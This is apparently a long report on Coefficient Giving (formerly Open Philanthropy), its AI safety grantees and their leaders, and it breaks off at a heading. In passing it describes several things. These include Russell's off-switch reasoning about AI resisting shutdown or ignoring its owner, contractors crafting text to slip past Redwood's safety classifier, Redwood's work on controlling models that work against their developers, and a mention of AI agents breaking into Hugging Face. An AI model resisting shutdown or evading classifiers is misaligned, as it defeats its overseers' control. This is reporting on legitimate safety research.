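# Who runs the largest AI safety organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, and how they steer them

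## The funder, its grants and who leads each organisation

Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which covers research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It gives grants to nonprofits and university centres and does little of this work itself. Its grantees include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the RAND Corporation and a cluster of groups in Berkeley, California. Each has its own head and its own theory of change, an account of how its work leads to the result it wants. Many of the heads also have to keep persuading one large funder to support their work.

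Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 after working at a hedge fund. In 2011 GiveWell began a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to look at causes beyond GiveWell's proven charities. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and split off as a separate organisation in 2017. It shared people and ideas with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and several of its AI grantees came from the same community. It began making AI grants in 2015.

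Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion directed across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so roughly four-fifths still came from Tuna and Moskovitz. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name, it said it had given over $4 billion with the couple and wanted to advise many more donors. It also told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that journalists had come to meetings believing it was part of OpenAI. For AI grantees, the change was mostly in labels. Programmes became funds that outside donors can pay into, and the team for field-building (training, fellowships, offices and events that bring people into a field) kept its members and structure.

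Alexander Berger, who wrote that letter, is chief executive, a post he once shared with Karnofsky. Emily Oehlsen, the president, runs the AI and biosecurity grants under him. She joined in 2021 after jobs at DeepMind and Uber, and according to her staff biography, Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, she has also led the global health and farm animal programmes. She almost certainly wrote Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its writer mentions having led AI and biosecurity grantmaking for eighteen months and thanks George Rosenfeld as deputy, which fits Oehlsen and nobody else on the staff.

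Rosenfeld oversees the technical AI safety and field-building teams, according to Coefficient Giving's *George Rosenfeld*, and Coefficient Giving's *Ben Esche* lists Esche as interim head of field-building. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until 2015, leads on AI governance. Claire Zabel has a newer team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. The funder uses that term for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This group of decision-makers is fairly new. Berger wrote that the rest of the leadership team had been in their roles for less than six months at the start of 2025, and three of the longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy (Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson) left during that year.

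They have much more to give away than their predecessors did. Oehlsen puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects over $1 billion in 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million. The increase seems to be larger than the funder had planned. In March Berger cautioned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, since he would rather build organisations able to absorb money later. These totals count commitments, and several of the big ones run for two or three years, so grantees will not spend $1 billion in 2026. Berger's letter gives lower figures, $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, which cover only technical AI safety.

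Oehlsen favours moving quickly because she thinks transformative AI may be close and expects a wave of new donors. The funder wants larger organisations to be ready for those donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so she reasons that a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

### How a grant can steer its recipient

Some proposals reach the funder through an open call, and others come from grantees whose last grant is running out. Increasingly, though, the staff decide that a project ought to exist, look for a founder and help that person begin. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, gives examples such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. In September the funder turned this approach into a public call for founders. Coefficient Giving's *About Project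 Tailwind* compares the missing institutions to accident investigators in aviation and auditors in finance.

One grantmaker investigates each proposal, however it arrives, and can influence the project at this stage by commenting on strategy, asking for a larger budget for one strand of work and a smaller one for another, or changing the length of the grant. Approval has become quick. Oehlsen says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician and Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Faster approval spares grantees months of uncertainty, but it also gives fewer people the chance to object.

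The type of grant determines how much freedom the recipient has. With general support, a head can spend the money on any of the organisation's work, and the funder's main chance to disagree comes when the grant ends. A project grant fixes the purpose in advance. With a discretionary gift, which the funder used with RAND, the institution's head decides how to allocate the money and so becomes a kind of grantmaker too. With conditional tranches, the funder promises a sum but releases part of it only if the grantee meets agreed terms.

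The head of an organisation feels the funder's judgement most when a grant is up for renewal, and outsiders can't easily tell why a renewal is missing or late. Under the May recruitment post, a commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for another AI safety funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked how grantmaking staff could be the bottleneck. Someone replied from the funder's side that a well-regarded grantee may lack money because it is trying to diversify its funders, because its next project falls below the funder's bar for cost-effectiveness, because the funder paid it recently and cannot keep reassessing it, or because it is waiting in a queue. Only the second reason is a judgement of the work, but a head who hears nothing for six months has little way of telling which applies.

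Lately the funder has relied on a gentler method, asking grantees for bigger plans. Oehlsen describes urging the strongest grantees to think about how they could spend more, especially on computing and on salaries that compete with those at AI companies, and she is proud of cases where grantmakers drew out larger proposals. This changes organisations, even if few of their heads would call it pressure, because a group that doubles its staff on one funder's encouragement needs that funder more afterwards. Berger warned his staff about a related danger, the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation treats its grantees "almost like subcontractors". He argued that funding whatever clears a common bar leaves more room for what grantees know. He also wants staff to take ownership of whole problems, and admits that the two aims conflict.

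### Resolution's $160 million

The funder's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving leads it. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced models. In *Reflections on AISI*, he said he left the institute because of family reasons and a move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. His co-founders came from Timaeus, a smaller research nonprofit, and from the institute's alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

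Irving is betting on theory. Resolution says alignment work at the AI companies is mostly reactive, and that researchers there find methods that work in tests but cannot say when those methods will fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to expect that good behaviour in training will carry over to situations nobody can control. One approach is to prove that a training method, run for long enough on enough data, leaves only a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour. A candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can spot errors. The founders do not expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual practice closer to those assumptions. Timaeus's researchers add singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how the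 shape of a learning problem affects what a network learns. The founders say that any of these approaches could fail.

They also plan to hand much of the work to AI, which is expensive. In one project, a Resolution researcher had AI agents translate a large piece of mathematics into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that the work took about a week, produced some 600,000 lines and cost an estimated $135,000 in model usage.

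Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant with an unconditional base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The founders had originally set out to raise $100–150 million, so the base alone falls just inside their range and the full sum exceeds it. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

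According to Resolution, the funder has left the choice of research to Irving. Under a federated structure, he delegates much of that choice to research directors, who report to him but have wide autonomy over direction and hiring. Nearly a third of the money depends partly on whether Resolution can recruit, which gives Irving a reason to grow towards the 40 to 80 staff he wants within two years. The founders worry that they will draw experienced researchers away from smaller groups. The base funding includes a small budget for regranting, so Resolution will also fund some other groups in the field.

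Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to start with, though Resolution says it will seek a mixture of sources once it has results. Irving and his co-founders stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they could say so loudly if they found only obstacles to alignment. Nothing in the grant stops them from doing that, but relying on one funder could constrain them too, and this won't be tested until a renewal decision in a couple of years.

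The largest single grants now go partly to newer organisations. The older grantees still matter, partly because the newcomers draw on them. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group that will continue MIRI's work on agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of minds that could apply to systems nobody has built yet. One of its members, Sam Eisenstat, was still on MIRI's staff list in May 2026. Gillen adds that joining does not mean endorsing Resolution's other work, and that delaying superintelligence generally matters more than technical research, a view much closer to MIRI's than to that of most of the funder's grantees. The older groups also supply people. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, started as a student side project with a $250,000 grant and now reports that over 80% of its alumni work in the field. Only the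 older organisations have been through renewals, refusals and changes of leader, so any evidence of how the funder behaves over time has to come from them.

### Who leads each organisation

Small nonprofits often change leaders with little announcement. The last column of the table gives the date of the latest information for each entry, and the leader may have changed between then and December 2026.

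| Organisation | Head | In post since | Predecessor | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Malo Bourgon, chief executive | 2023 | Nate Soares, now president | May 2026 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Helen Toner, interim executive director | September 2025 | Dewey Murdick | Late 2025 |
| RAND | Jason Matheny, president and chief executive | July 2022 | Michael Rich | 2025 |
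| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Remco Zwetsloot, executive director | 2022 | None (co-founder) | 2025 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Stuart Russell, director | 2016 | None (founder) | 2025 |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, chief executive | About 2023 | Nate Thomas | 2025 |
| Constellation | Nate Thomas | Its founding | None (co-founder) | 2025 |
| MATS | Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, co-executive directors | 2022 | Student organisers | 2025 |
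| Centre for the Governance of AI | Ben Garfinkel, director | 2021, at first as acting director | Allan Dafoe | 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla, executive director | 2022 | None (co-founder) | April 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave, chief executive | 2022 | None (co-founder) | March 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks, executive director | 2022 | None (co-founder) | 2025 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Jenny Marron, executive director | By 2025 | Unclear | 2025 |
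| Resolution | Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | None (co-founder) | 2026 |

Most of these organisations are run by founders or co-founders, so a grant to one of them is largely a bet on a person. MIRI has changed leaders, but its *Team* page still lists Soares as president and Eliezer Yudkowsky as co-founder. Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University in 2018 and left for DeepMind in 2021. He had argued that early research on AI governance was valuable largely because it produced experts who would be ready when governments and companies had to make decisions. Garfinkel has kept to that approach, pairing policy research with fellowships whose alumni go on to governments, AI companies and think tanks.

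Epoch AI gathers data on how fast AI is advancing and what drives it. *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Sevilla as the head of a staff of researchers and engineers. The funder's 2026 renewal gives Epoch $68 million over three years, or nearly $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity and add work on the economics of AI. Epoch's work depends on trust, which it has strained once. OpenAI paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and in January 2025 Epoch conceded that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who contributed.

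Gleave, listed on FAR.AI's *Team* page as co-founder and chief executive, has gone furthest in reducing dependence on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and says that having several funders protects the group's independence. The announcement doesn't break down the amounts by funder, and CSET, another of the five, receives grants from Coefficient Giving, so FAR.AI may depend on Coefficient Giving more than the list suggests. Gleave plans to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30, add a team on technical questions in governance, and run more workshops and fellowships.

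Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, combines research with public persuasion at the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 he got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre also builds benchmarks and gives outside researchers computing time. He still writes for a general audience. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

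In 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit close to effective altruism. Under Marron, it has focused on practical advice for US policymakers, for instance on export controls for AI chips and the security of advanced models. It also runs a fellowship for people moving into AI policy.

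## Policy research at CSET and RAND

Much of Open Philanthropy's money for policy research has gone to organisations led by Jason Matheny. He founded CSET in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, left for the White House in 2021 and became president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation in July 2022. Nine months later Open Philanthropy began giving RAND money too, for Matheny to spend as he thought best. CSET and RAND both advise the US government on technology and security, and they write largely for officials, military officers and congressional staff. Much of what they publish, such as research on Chinese military purchasing, wouldn't strike most people as AI safety.

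### CSET from Matheny to Murdick

Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, from 2015 to 2018. He had also worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from cells. Anderson's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2019) quotes his reason for starting a think tank: "There's huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply."

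Open Philanthropy's staff gave a more specific reason in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. They thought US security officials too often equated technological superiority with security, as Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette*. A country that leads in AI can still have an accident with its own systems, or get into an arms race in which one side strikes first, and the staff thought that single-minded pursuit of the lead made such outcomes more likely. They wanted officials to hear this from advisers whom the officials already respected. Matheny had the security credentials, and he shared the funder's interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

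Open Philanthropy's staff warned that nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well, so useful advice might be years off. They also feared that CSET would draw officials' attention to AI too soon and bring on harmful regulation. Critics later accused Open Philanthropy itself of pushing for regulation. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and the staff wrote that if he left, "we would need to reconsider our support".

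Matheny left after two years, in March 2021, to work on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science, took over. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August it added $38.9 million in general support over three years. Whatever reconsidering its staff did, they made a large new commitment under a different director. Funders rarely write down in advance what they would do if a leader left, and this case suggests that a grantee can survive losing the person the funder thought it was backing. It helped that Murdick and Toner, both from the founding team, were still there.

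The three grants come to $101.9 million. CSET described the August increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the grant page lists, and also put the total for 2019 to 2025 at over $100 million. Murdick argued that this money made CSET unlike other think tanks, because its researchers could choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Many policy institutes depend on short-term contracts and study what their clients want. CSET avoided this by relying on one patient funder, which left it exposed to that funder's decisions instead.

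By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former employees worked at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress, and Murdick saw preparing people for such jobs as one of CSET's purposes. He had managed data and research programmes at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and as director he invested in data that other think tanks didn't have. CSET built public tools that map scientific research and the supply chain for advanced chips. Near the end of his tenure, its analysts reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contract awards related to AI to see which companies were selling to the People's Liberation Army. They found newer commercial suppliers alongside the traditional state-owned contractors.

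### Helen Toner's CSET

Toner has closer ties to Open Philanthropy than either of her predecessors had when they took the job. She worked there on AI policy as a senior analyst, then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing before joining CSET as its first director of strategy. CSET appointed her interim executive director from 2 September 2025 (CSET, 2025). She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but CSET's current staff biography, which has entries up to August, gives her title as executive director. The university probably made the appointment permanent between those dates.

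Toner is best known for her role at OpenAI. She joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Staff and investors revolted, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. She later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors, and that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by OpenAI to review the episode found that the vote resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety.

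CSET had a small part in this. Weeks before the vote, Altman had complained to Toner about a CSET paper she co-wrote, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. She was publishing on AI companies while sitting on OpenAI's board. Under CSET's *Funding Policy*, staff must disclose outside interests to their managers, and CSET can add disclosures to a report or take someone off a project. But it keeps its register of interests internal, so outsiders can't check how it handled a case like hers.

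Toner began as head with a strategic review, and she lists the resulting priorities in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CSET will do more analysis of the American and Chinese technology industries and continue its work on how the US can responsibly use AI in national security. It is investing in Project ATLAS, which uses language models to extract information from huge collections of research papers and spot emerging areas of science. It will also expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

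The last of these is closest to the funder's main concern. In summer 2025, shortly before Toner took over, CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that do AI research. She said insiders discussed the subject constantly, but policymakers hardly discussed it. The experts disagreed strongly, so the organisers tried to identify exactly where they disagreed and what data might settle it. Toner has also brought in Cara LaPointe as director of analysis and launched an advisory board, whose six founding members include Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Biden.

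Toner's Senate testimony on 22 April 2026 shows how she tries to fit these interests together. The hearing was about Chinese theft of American innovation, and she spoke about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to CSET (2026), she told senators there was strong evidence that some Chinese companies were using American models this way. She recommended measures that would also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models. She also warned against protecting trade secrets at the expense of transparency about advanced AI. In an exchange with Senator Josh Hawley, she said that as things stand, the AI would win any race between the US and China. She wants the US to stay ahead, but thinks a lead is of little use if nobody can control the systems.

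This is close to the argument that persuaded Open Philanthropy to fund CSET in 2019. It is less clear whether CSET's work as a whole advances that argument. In 2025 CSET held a symposium titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition* and a conference on Chinese AI with the chairman of the House China committee as the main speaker. Its research also informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Someone who fears an AI race could reasonably say that this work contributes to one. The best reply is that the China research gets Toner invited to events where she can also talk about losing control of AI, such as the April hearing. We can't tell from one hearing whether the senators took more from her warning or from the evidence against China.

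CSET also has to raise money from donors outside the university, and it had secured funding only through 2025. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor in the top band of CSET's overall donor list, at $10 million or more, but it isn't listed among the 2025 donors. CSET could have been spending instalments or savings from earlier grants that year, so the relationship may not be over, but other donors now matter more.

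Craig Falls and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, each gave CSET at least $1 million in 2025. Eric Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation and two other foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave less. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged over $14 million a year across seven years. All the listed 2025 gifts except those from Falls and Google.org total less than $4.5 million, so those two would have had to give roughly $10 million between them to match that average. In 2022, Hewlett committed $3 million over three years to CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. In October 2024, it gave $275,000 for a single year.

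A wider set of donors would make CSET less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but some of those donors have business interests in what it studies. Google develops advanced AI, and Nvidia, which gave less than $15,000 in 2025, sells the chips whose export CSET analyses. CSET says its researchers and policymakers' questions determine its agenda. That was easier to ensure when most of its money came from a foundation that sold no AI products, even if the foundation's donors had investments and strong opinions of their own.

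### Matheny's discretionary money at RAND

RAND is much older and larger than CSET. It grew out of US Air Force research after the Second World War and now studies subjects ranging from nuclear strategy to schools. Open Philanthropy has mostly supported its AI work through gifts to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million this way, explaining that Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grants, recommended the gift.

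| Date | AI gift | Matheny's use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school and a China research centre |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and the research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
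| September 2025 | $10 million | Canary, a project to test advanced AI |

These gifts total $39.5 million. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $14 million for biosecurity, also at Matheny's discretion, which he used for pandemic preparedness research and for training people for the field.

Matheny used the AI money to build a small version of what he had started at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the range of projects in October 2023, from training to China studies. The research fund paid for work that policymakers needed but no agency had commissioned. Open Philanthropy's 2024 gift supported the Technology and Security Policy Center, a permanent home for research on AI and security. Its founding director was Jeff Alstott, who had worked at IARPA and in the White House.

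Canary is a partnership with METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project aims to develop tests that can reveal risks before a company releases a model, and to share the results. The project also has other backers. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, which brings donors together behind large projects, raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. The funder's $10 million may be part of that total or an addition to it.

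RAND would continue without Coefficient Giving's money, which is a small part of its budget. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue at $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, from more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. US federal agencies supplied about 70% of it. Coefficient Giving's AI gifts averaged about $13 million a year from 2023 to 2025, or less than 3% of that revenue.

But the percentage understates how much the money mattered to Matheny. Federal clients pay for the studies they want, and RAND's president can't simply redirect an Air Force contract to AI risk. The AI gifts let him start new centres without waiting for a government client to ask, and he had more freedom in spending them than most grantees have. RAND received $59.2 million in contributions in 2025, and if that figure includes the AI gifts, an average year's worth would be more than a fifth of it. The gifts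 came in fairly small instalments, so the funder could decide several times in less than three years whether to continue, and Matheny had less assurance of further money than most grantees. CSET, by contrast, had five years of money promised at the start.

### Horizon and the 2023 controversy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service influences policy by recruiting people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and related fields, training them in how Washington works, and helping them find positions in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, who had studied the AI workforce at CSET, co-founded it in 2022 and runs it. Its main fellowship began as an Open Philanthropy programme, which Horizon took over and expanded. Host organisations interview candidates and choose whom to take. Horizon then pays or helps to pay the fellows, who work under their host's supervision,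 usually for a year or two.

Washington already had privately funded fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and a federal law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits. Congressional offices like hosting fellows because they have small budgets and few technical experts. Through these fellowships, a donor can pay for someone who helps draft laws.

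In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon traced Open Philanthropy's money through Horizon to fellows at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and on committees central to AI legislation. Other fellows were at RAND and CSET. Critics in the article argued that the network steered officials towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that licensing rules for advanced AI would protect the leading companies, and pointed to Open Philanthropy's links with OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

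Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda for its fellows to carry out and didn't choose them for their views on AI. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon made its own decisions about fellows and placements.

In December, Bordelon's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* reported that RAND staff, including Alstott, had helped draft the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. The article also reported that RAND received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, which is consistent with the two 2023 gifts totalling $16 million. RAND defended the work as the kind of technical advice it gives to governments, and said donors did not determine its conclusions. Matheny had told employees, on a recording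 Bordelon obtained, that security agencies had asked RAND for analyses of catastrophic AI risk.

The reporting established that one funder was paying for a substantial share of the AI expertise around the US government, and that researchers at an institution it supported had worked on a major order. Both facts mattered to the public and were little known outside the field. The charge that the funding was undisclosed is harder to sustain, because Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon named its fellows, so anyone who knew where to look could have traced the funding. But most lobbyists or voters meeting a committee aide would not have known to look, and hosts could easily have told them who paid the aide's salary.

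Bordelon didn't show that Open Philanthropy had told a fellow or a RAND researcher what to recommend. In RAND's case, the overlap between the order and the funder's priorities has a simpler explanation. Matheny had worried about these risks for years, which was a large part of why the funder chose him, and in 2023 he publicly urged senators to make companies report large training runs. The funder didn't need to instruct him because he already agreed with it, and its money let him hire more people.

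That kind of influence is real, and a rule against donors interfering in research does not limit it. But the organisations it affects can still publish results that are inconvenient for the donor. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet. The plans made with the model were not significantly more viable. The finding applies only to the models of 2023, but it gave little support to a fear that Open Philanthropy took very seriously.

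That December, Bordelon also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Removing the philanthropic money would therefore have left companies funding a larger share of the fellows. It would have been better for every office to disclose who paid its fellows. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. Open Philanthropy continued to support Matheny, and $23.5 million of its AI gifts to RAND came after the stories appeared.

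## CHAI, Redwood Research, Constellation and MATS in Berkeley

In Berkeley, Open Philanthropy pays for technical research and much of what surrounds it, including offices and training, whereas in Washington it mostly backs people who advise the government. Its main Berkeley grantees are the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group; Redwood Research, a small lab; Constellation, which runs a shared office; and MATS, which trains new researchers. Redwood, Constellation and MATS work closely with one another and with Open Philanthropy's staff, so the funder can influence them in ordinary conversation as well as through grants.

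### Stuart Russell's CHAI

Stuart Russell founded CHAI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He was already one of the best-known people in AI, and he and Peter Norvig had written the textbook from which many students learn the subject. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million over five years to start the centre, and the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute also contributed. Few senior computer scientists took catastrophic risk seriously at the time, and students who wanted to work on it had trouble finding a supervisor. Russell's reputation made it less risky for them to choose the subject for a doctorate.

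Russell thinks researchers have been designing AI the wrong way. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective. If they leave out something that matters, a capable machine will pursue the objective anyway, and it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

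Suppose a household robot finds a pile of old newspapers while clearing a study. It estimates an 80% chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 points to her, and a 20% chance that she wants to keep them, in which case throwing them out is worth minus 30. Throwing them out is therefore worth 2 points on average (8 minus 6), and leaving them is worth nothing. If the robot starts to throw them out but lets her stop it, she will do so only if she wants to keep them, so this option is worth 8 points on average. A robot whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences therefore does best by letting her stop it.

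Russell, his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues worked out the general version in the paper *The Off-Switch Game*. If U is the unknown value of an action to the owner, acting at once is worth the average of U. Deferring to her is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which is never lower than the value of acting at once or doing nothing.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on an owner who knows what she wants and doesn't make mistakes. Once the robot is sure the newspapers are rubbish, it gains nothing by letting her object, and if it also thinks she makes mistakes, it expects to do better by ignoring her. Researchers at MIRI made a version of this objection, arguing that a machine that had learned all it could from people would stop deferring to them, even if it had misunderstood them. AI companies train models on people's judgements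 of which answers are better, which fits Russell's view that machines have to learn preferences, but this training doesn't produce a machine that keeps track of how unsure it is about its own purpose.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with $11.4 million over five years, or about $2.3 million a year, mainly for research by graduate students and postdocs. Russell is more secure than the other heads in Berkeley because he is a tenured professor. He also became faculty director of the university's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public when it opened in 2022. He now shares that job with Jodi Halpern, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern joins computer scientist Stuart Russell as co-director*. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding CHAI, he would keep his post and his public platform, but his students would have a harder time.

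He has used this freedom to speak about policy. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Inside CHAI he steers lightly. He chose to spend most of the renewal on students, though he could have built a lab around his own proposal. Much of CHAI's influence has come from people who left, often to work on other approaches. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Rohin Shah went to DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI.

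### Redwood Research's false start

Redwood began in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. Nate Thomas was chief executive, and his co-founders included Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had worked at MIRI. They planned to double the technical staff every six months, a plan Shlegeris now calls foolish. He and Greenblatt speak frankly about what happened next in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

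For the first project, the team took a language model that continued snippets of fan fiction and tried to make sure it never described anyone getting injured. Injuries were a test case for removing one kind of bad behaviour completely, since a single failure by a powerful AI system might cause a catastrophe. The team trained a second model, a classifier, to read each continuation and reject the violent ones. Contractors then wrote passages meant to slip past it, using a software tool that showed which words the classifier was reacting to and suggested replacements. The team used the passages that got through to train the classifier again.

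This made the classifier harder to fool, but not reliable. With the tool, contractors needed about 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Redwood's first write-up overstated the result, and several people complained. Shlegeris says the most helpful of them was Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives. Redwood apologised in a follow-up and gave a more cautious account. An anonymous critique of Redwood in 2023 pointed out that one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives also sat on Redwood's board, so the funder had a formal role there as well as an informal one.

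The paper got into a leading machine learning conference, but Shlegeris thinks the project went surprisingly badly. Anthropic later built similar classifiers to stop its models from answering dangerous questions, but when he asked a researcher there about Redwood's paper, the researcher said it hadn't had much influence. He thinks the team should have assumed it would be bad at its first project and picked one that took a month. He also regrets the exaggeration, which he puts down to competing with Anthropic for recruits and feeling that Redwood had to look strong.

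Redwood did better at teaching. In December 2021 it brought about 40 people to Berkeley for a three-week intensive course in machine learning, and Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of them now work on AI safety. One participant, Beth Barnes, went on to found METR. Ryan Greenblatt came to write teaching material for the course and stayed as a researcher.

Redwood also assigned much of its staff to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. By late 2022 the team had a way to measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounted for. They tested other researchers' explanations and some of their own, and the scores were poor. Shlegeris and Greenblatt now think Redwood should probably have skipped interpretability.

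As they lost confidence in it, people left, partly by choice and partly because Shlegeris wanted them to. Redwood had about 20 people in mid-2022, including interns, and four full-time staff by late 2023. For a while, only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained. After two years as chief executive, Thomas moved to Constellation, though Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* still lists him as chair of Redwood's board. Shlegeris took over as chief executive, and Greenblatt, who had argued for a smaller organisation, became chief scientist.

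Under them, Redwood has concentrated on limiting the harm from AI models that may be working against their developers. The idea grew out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, who suggested spending the last twenty minutes on what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Greenblatt then worked on the question for months. Her suggestion probably affected Redwood's research more than any of Open Philanthropy's formal decisions did.

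Shlegeris and Greenblatt nearly closed Redwood anyway. They thought the best way to get their ideas used might be to publish them and then take jobs at AI companies. When staff asked how secure their jobs were, they said they didn't know. In the end they stayed at Redwood and started hiring again, and by mid-2025 it had 12 full-time employees.

### From $9 million to $70 million

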